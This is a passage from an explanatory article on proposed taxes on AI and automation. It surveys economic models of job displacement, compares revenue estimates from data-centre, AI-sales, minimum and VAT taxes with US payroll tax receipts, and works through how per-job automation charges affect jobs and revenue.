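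- Displaced workers recover only part of their income. If they found better-paid work, companies would automate too little, and a subsidy would be the right policy.
- The measure of welfare counts dollars of profit and wages. This understates the benefit to customers when more productive AI makes goods cheaper.

The tax authority would also have to know how many jobs each company had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using mandatory reports, payroll records and audits of purchases. Judging by New York's experience with its layoff form, companies' own reports would probably be unreliable.

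Other researchers have found different reasons to tax automation. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi found that companies automate too fast when displaced workers cannot borrow while they look for new careers. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a tax on robots makes sense while workers are stuck in occupations they chose before the robots arrived, but should fall to zero as those workers retire.

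Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell argue that any fixed policy is a gamble. They extend a standard model of automation and find that an AI tax designed for a world where AI replaces workers does great harm if AI makes them more productive instead, while a subsidy designed for the second world does great harm in the first. TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* reproduces their proposal for a national sales tax on AI use, under which an independent body would raise the rate when real wages fell and turn the tax into a subsidy when they rose. The Casar bill's rates also follow the labour market, but they never become a subsidy. Choi and Connell's proposal would avoid committing to one forecast, though somebody would still have to work out how much of a fall in wages was due to AI.

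### What would each tax raise?

Estimates of what these taxes would raise cover different years and countries, so the table shows each as an annual average, alongside the $1.8 trillion a year that US payroll taxes bring in for comparison.

| Tax | Revenue per year | Share of US payroll tax receipts | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per kWh on data centres | $1.8bn | 0.1% | Electricity use at its 2023 level |
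| 3% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales | $2.6bn | 0.1% | Worldwide sales at their mid-2026 rate |
| No full expensing for AI data centres | $3bn | 0.2% | Half of data centres counting as AI |
| 3% EU digital services tax | $6.7bn | 0.4% | No tax on AI models |
| 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales | $8.6bn | 0.5% | Customers buying as much as before |
| CAMT | $22bn | 1.2% | No later relief from the Treasury |
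| Minimum tax on the very rich, including unrealised gains | $50bn | 2.8% | Courts allowing it and share prices holding up |
| Pillar Two, all countries together | $90bn–$124bn | 5%–7% | A comparison of companies above and below the threshold |
| 5% US VAT | $220bn–$340bn | 12%–19% | How many goods and services it covers |

The figures for CAMT and the EU tax are official forecasts, and the one for Pillar Two is the OECD's estimate for 2024. The estimate for the very rich comes from the Treasury, which in 2024 expected President Biden's plan to raise about $500bn over ten years. The VAT range comes from a list of options that the CBO published the same year. The expensing figure is the annual average of a ten-year forecast by Lautz and colleagues, whose total falls from $29.9bn to $18.2bn once they allow for a slightly smaller economy. The electricity tax estimate comes from a member of Congress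 who sponsors the tax. The two figures for model sales are simple calculations based on revenue of about $86bn a year.

Even the lowest revenue estimates are probably too high. When Congress's estimators assess a new excise tax, they usually subtract a fifth to a quarter of the revenue, because the tax reduces the profits and wages that other taxes apply to.

Among the proposals aimed only at AI, all but Sen. Bernie Sanders's fund would raise less than 1% as much as payroll taxes do. A 5% payout on the fund's $7 trillion would equal 19% of payroll tax receipts, but only at today's share prices and if the fund could get the cash to pay it. The general taxes would raise far more than the AI taxes.

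AI sales will grow if AI replaces workers on a large scale. But a 10% tax on sales of AI models would replace a tenth of payroll tax receipts only if those sales reached $1.8 trillion, about 21 times what the two labs sell now. Sales would have to grow that much because AI is cheap compared with the wages it replaces.

### Slowing AI or raising money

Gordon and Patel see a conflict between slowing AI and raising money, but it does not affect every proposal. A windfall tax on profits would not discourage AI use, though they warn that significant revenue from it may be years away.

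For a tax on AI use, the conflict is weaker at low rates than at high ones. In the example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, different charges would have these effects on a company that started with 100 jobs, if the displaced workers stayed out of work:

| Charge per automated job | Jobs automated | Revenue from the charge | Payroll tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | $0 | $0.99m |
| $3,000 | 62 | $0.19m | $0.95m |
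| $30,000 | 35 | $1.05m | $0.54m |
| $60,000 | 5 | $0.30m | $0.08m |

Up to $32,500, a higher charge saves more jobs and raises more money. Above that, the government has to choose between the two. A $3,000 charge, 10% of what the AI costs, is about the size of the larger token taxes under discussion. It saves three jobs and recovers a fifth of the lost payroll tax. A $30,000 charge, 100% of the AI's cost, brings automation down to the level that suits the companies as a group. That is far higher than anything in the American bills.

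These figures assume that a company cannot avoid the charge by relabelling its software or moving work abroad. If it could, revenue would peak at a lower tax rate, and some of the jobs would leave the country instead of being saved.
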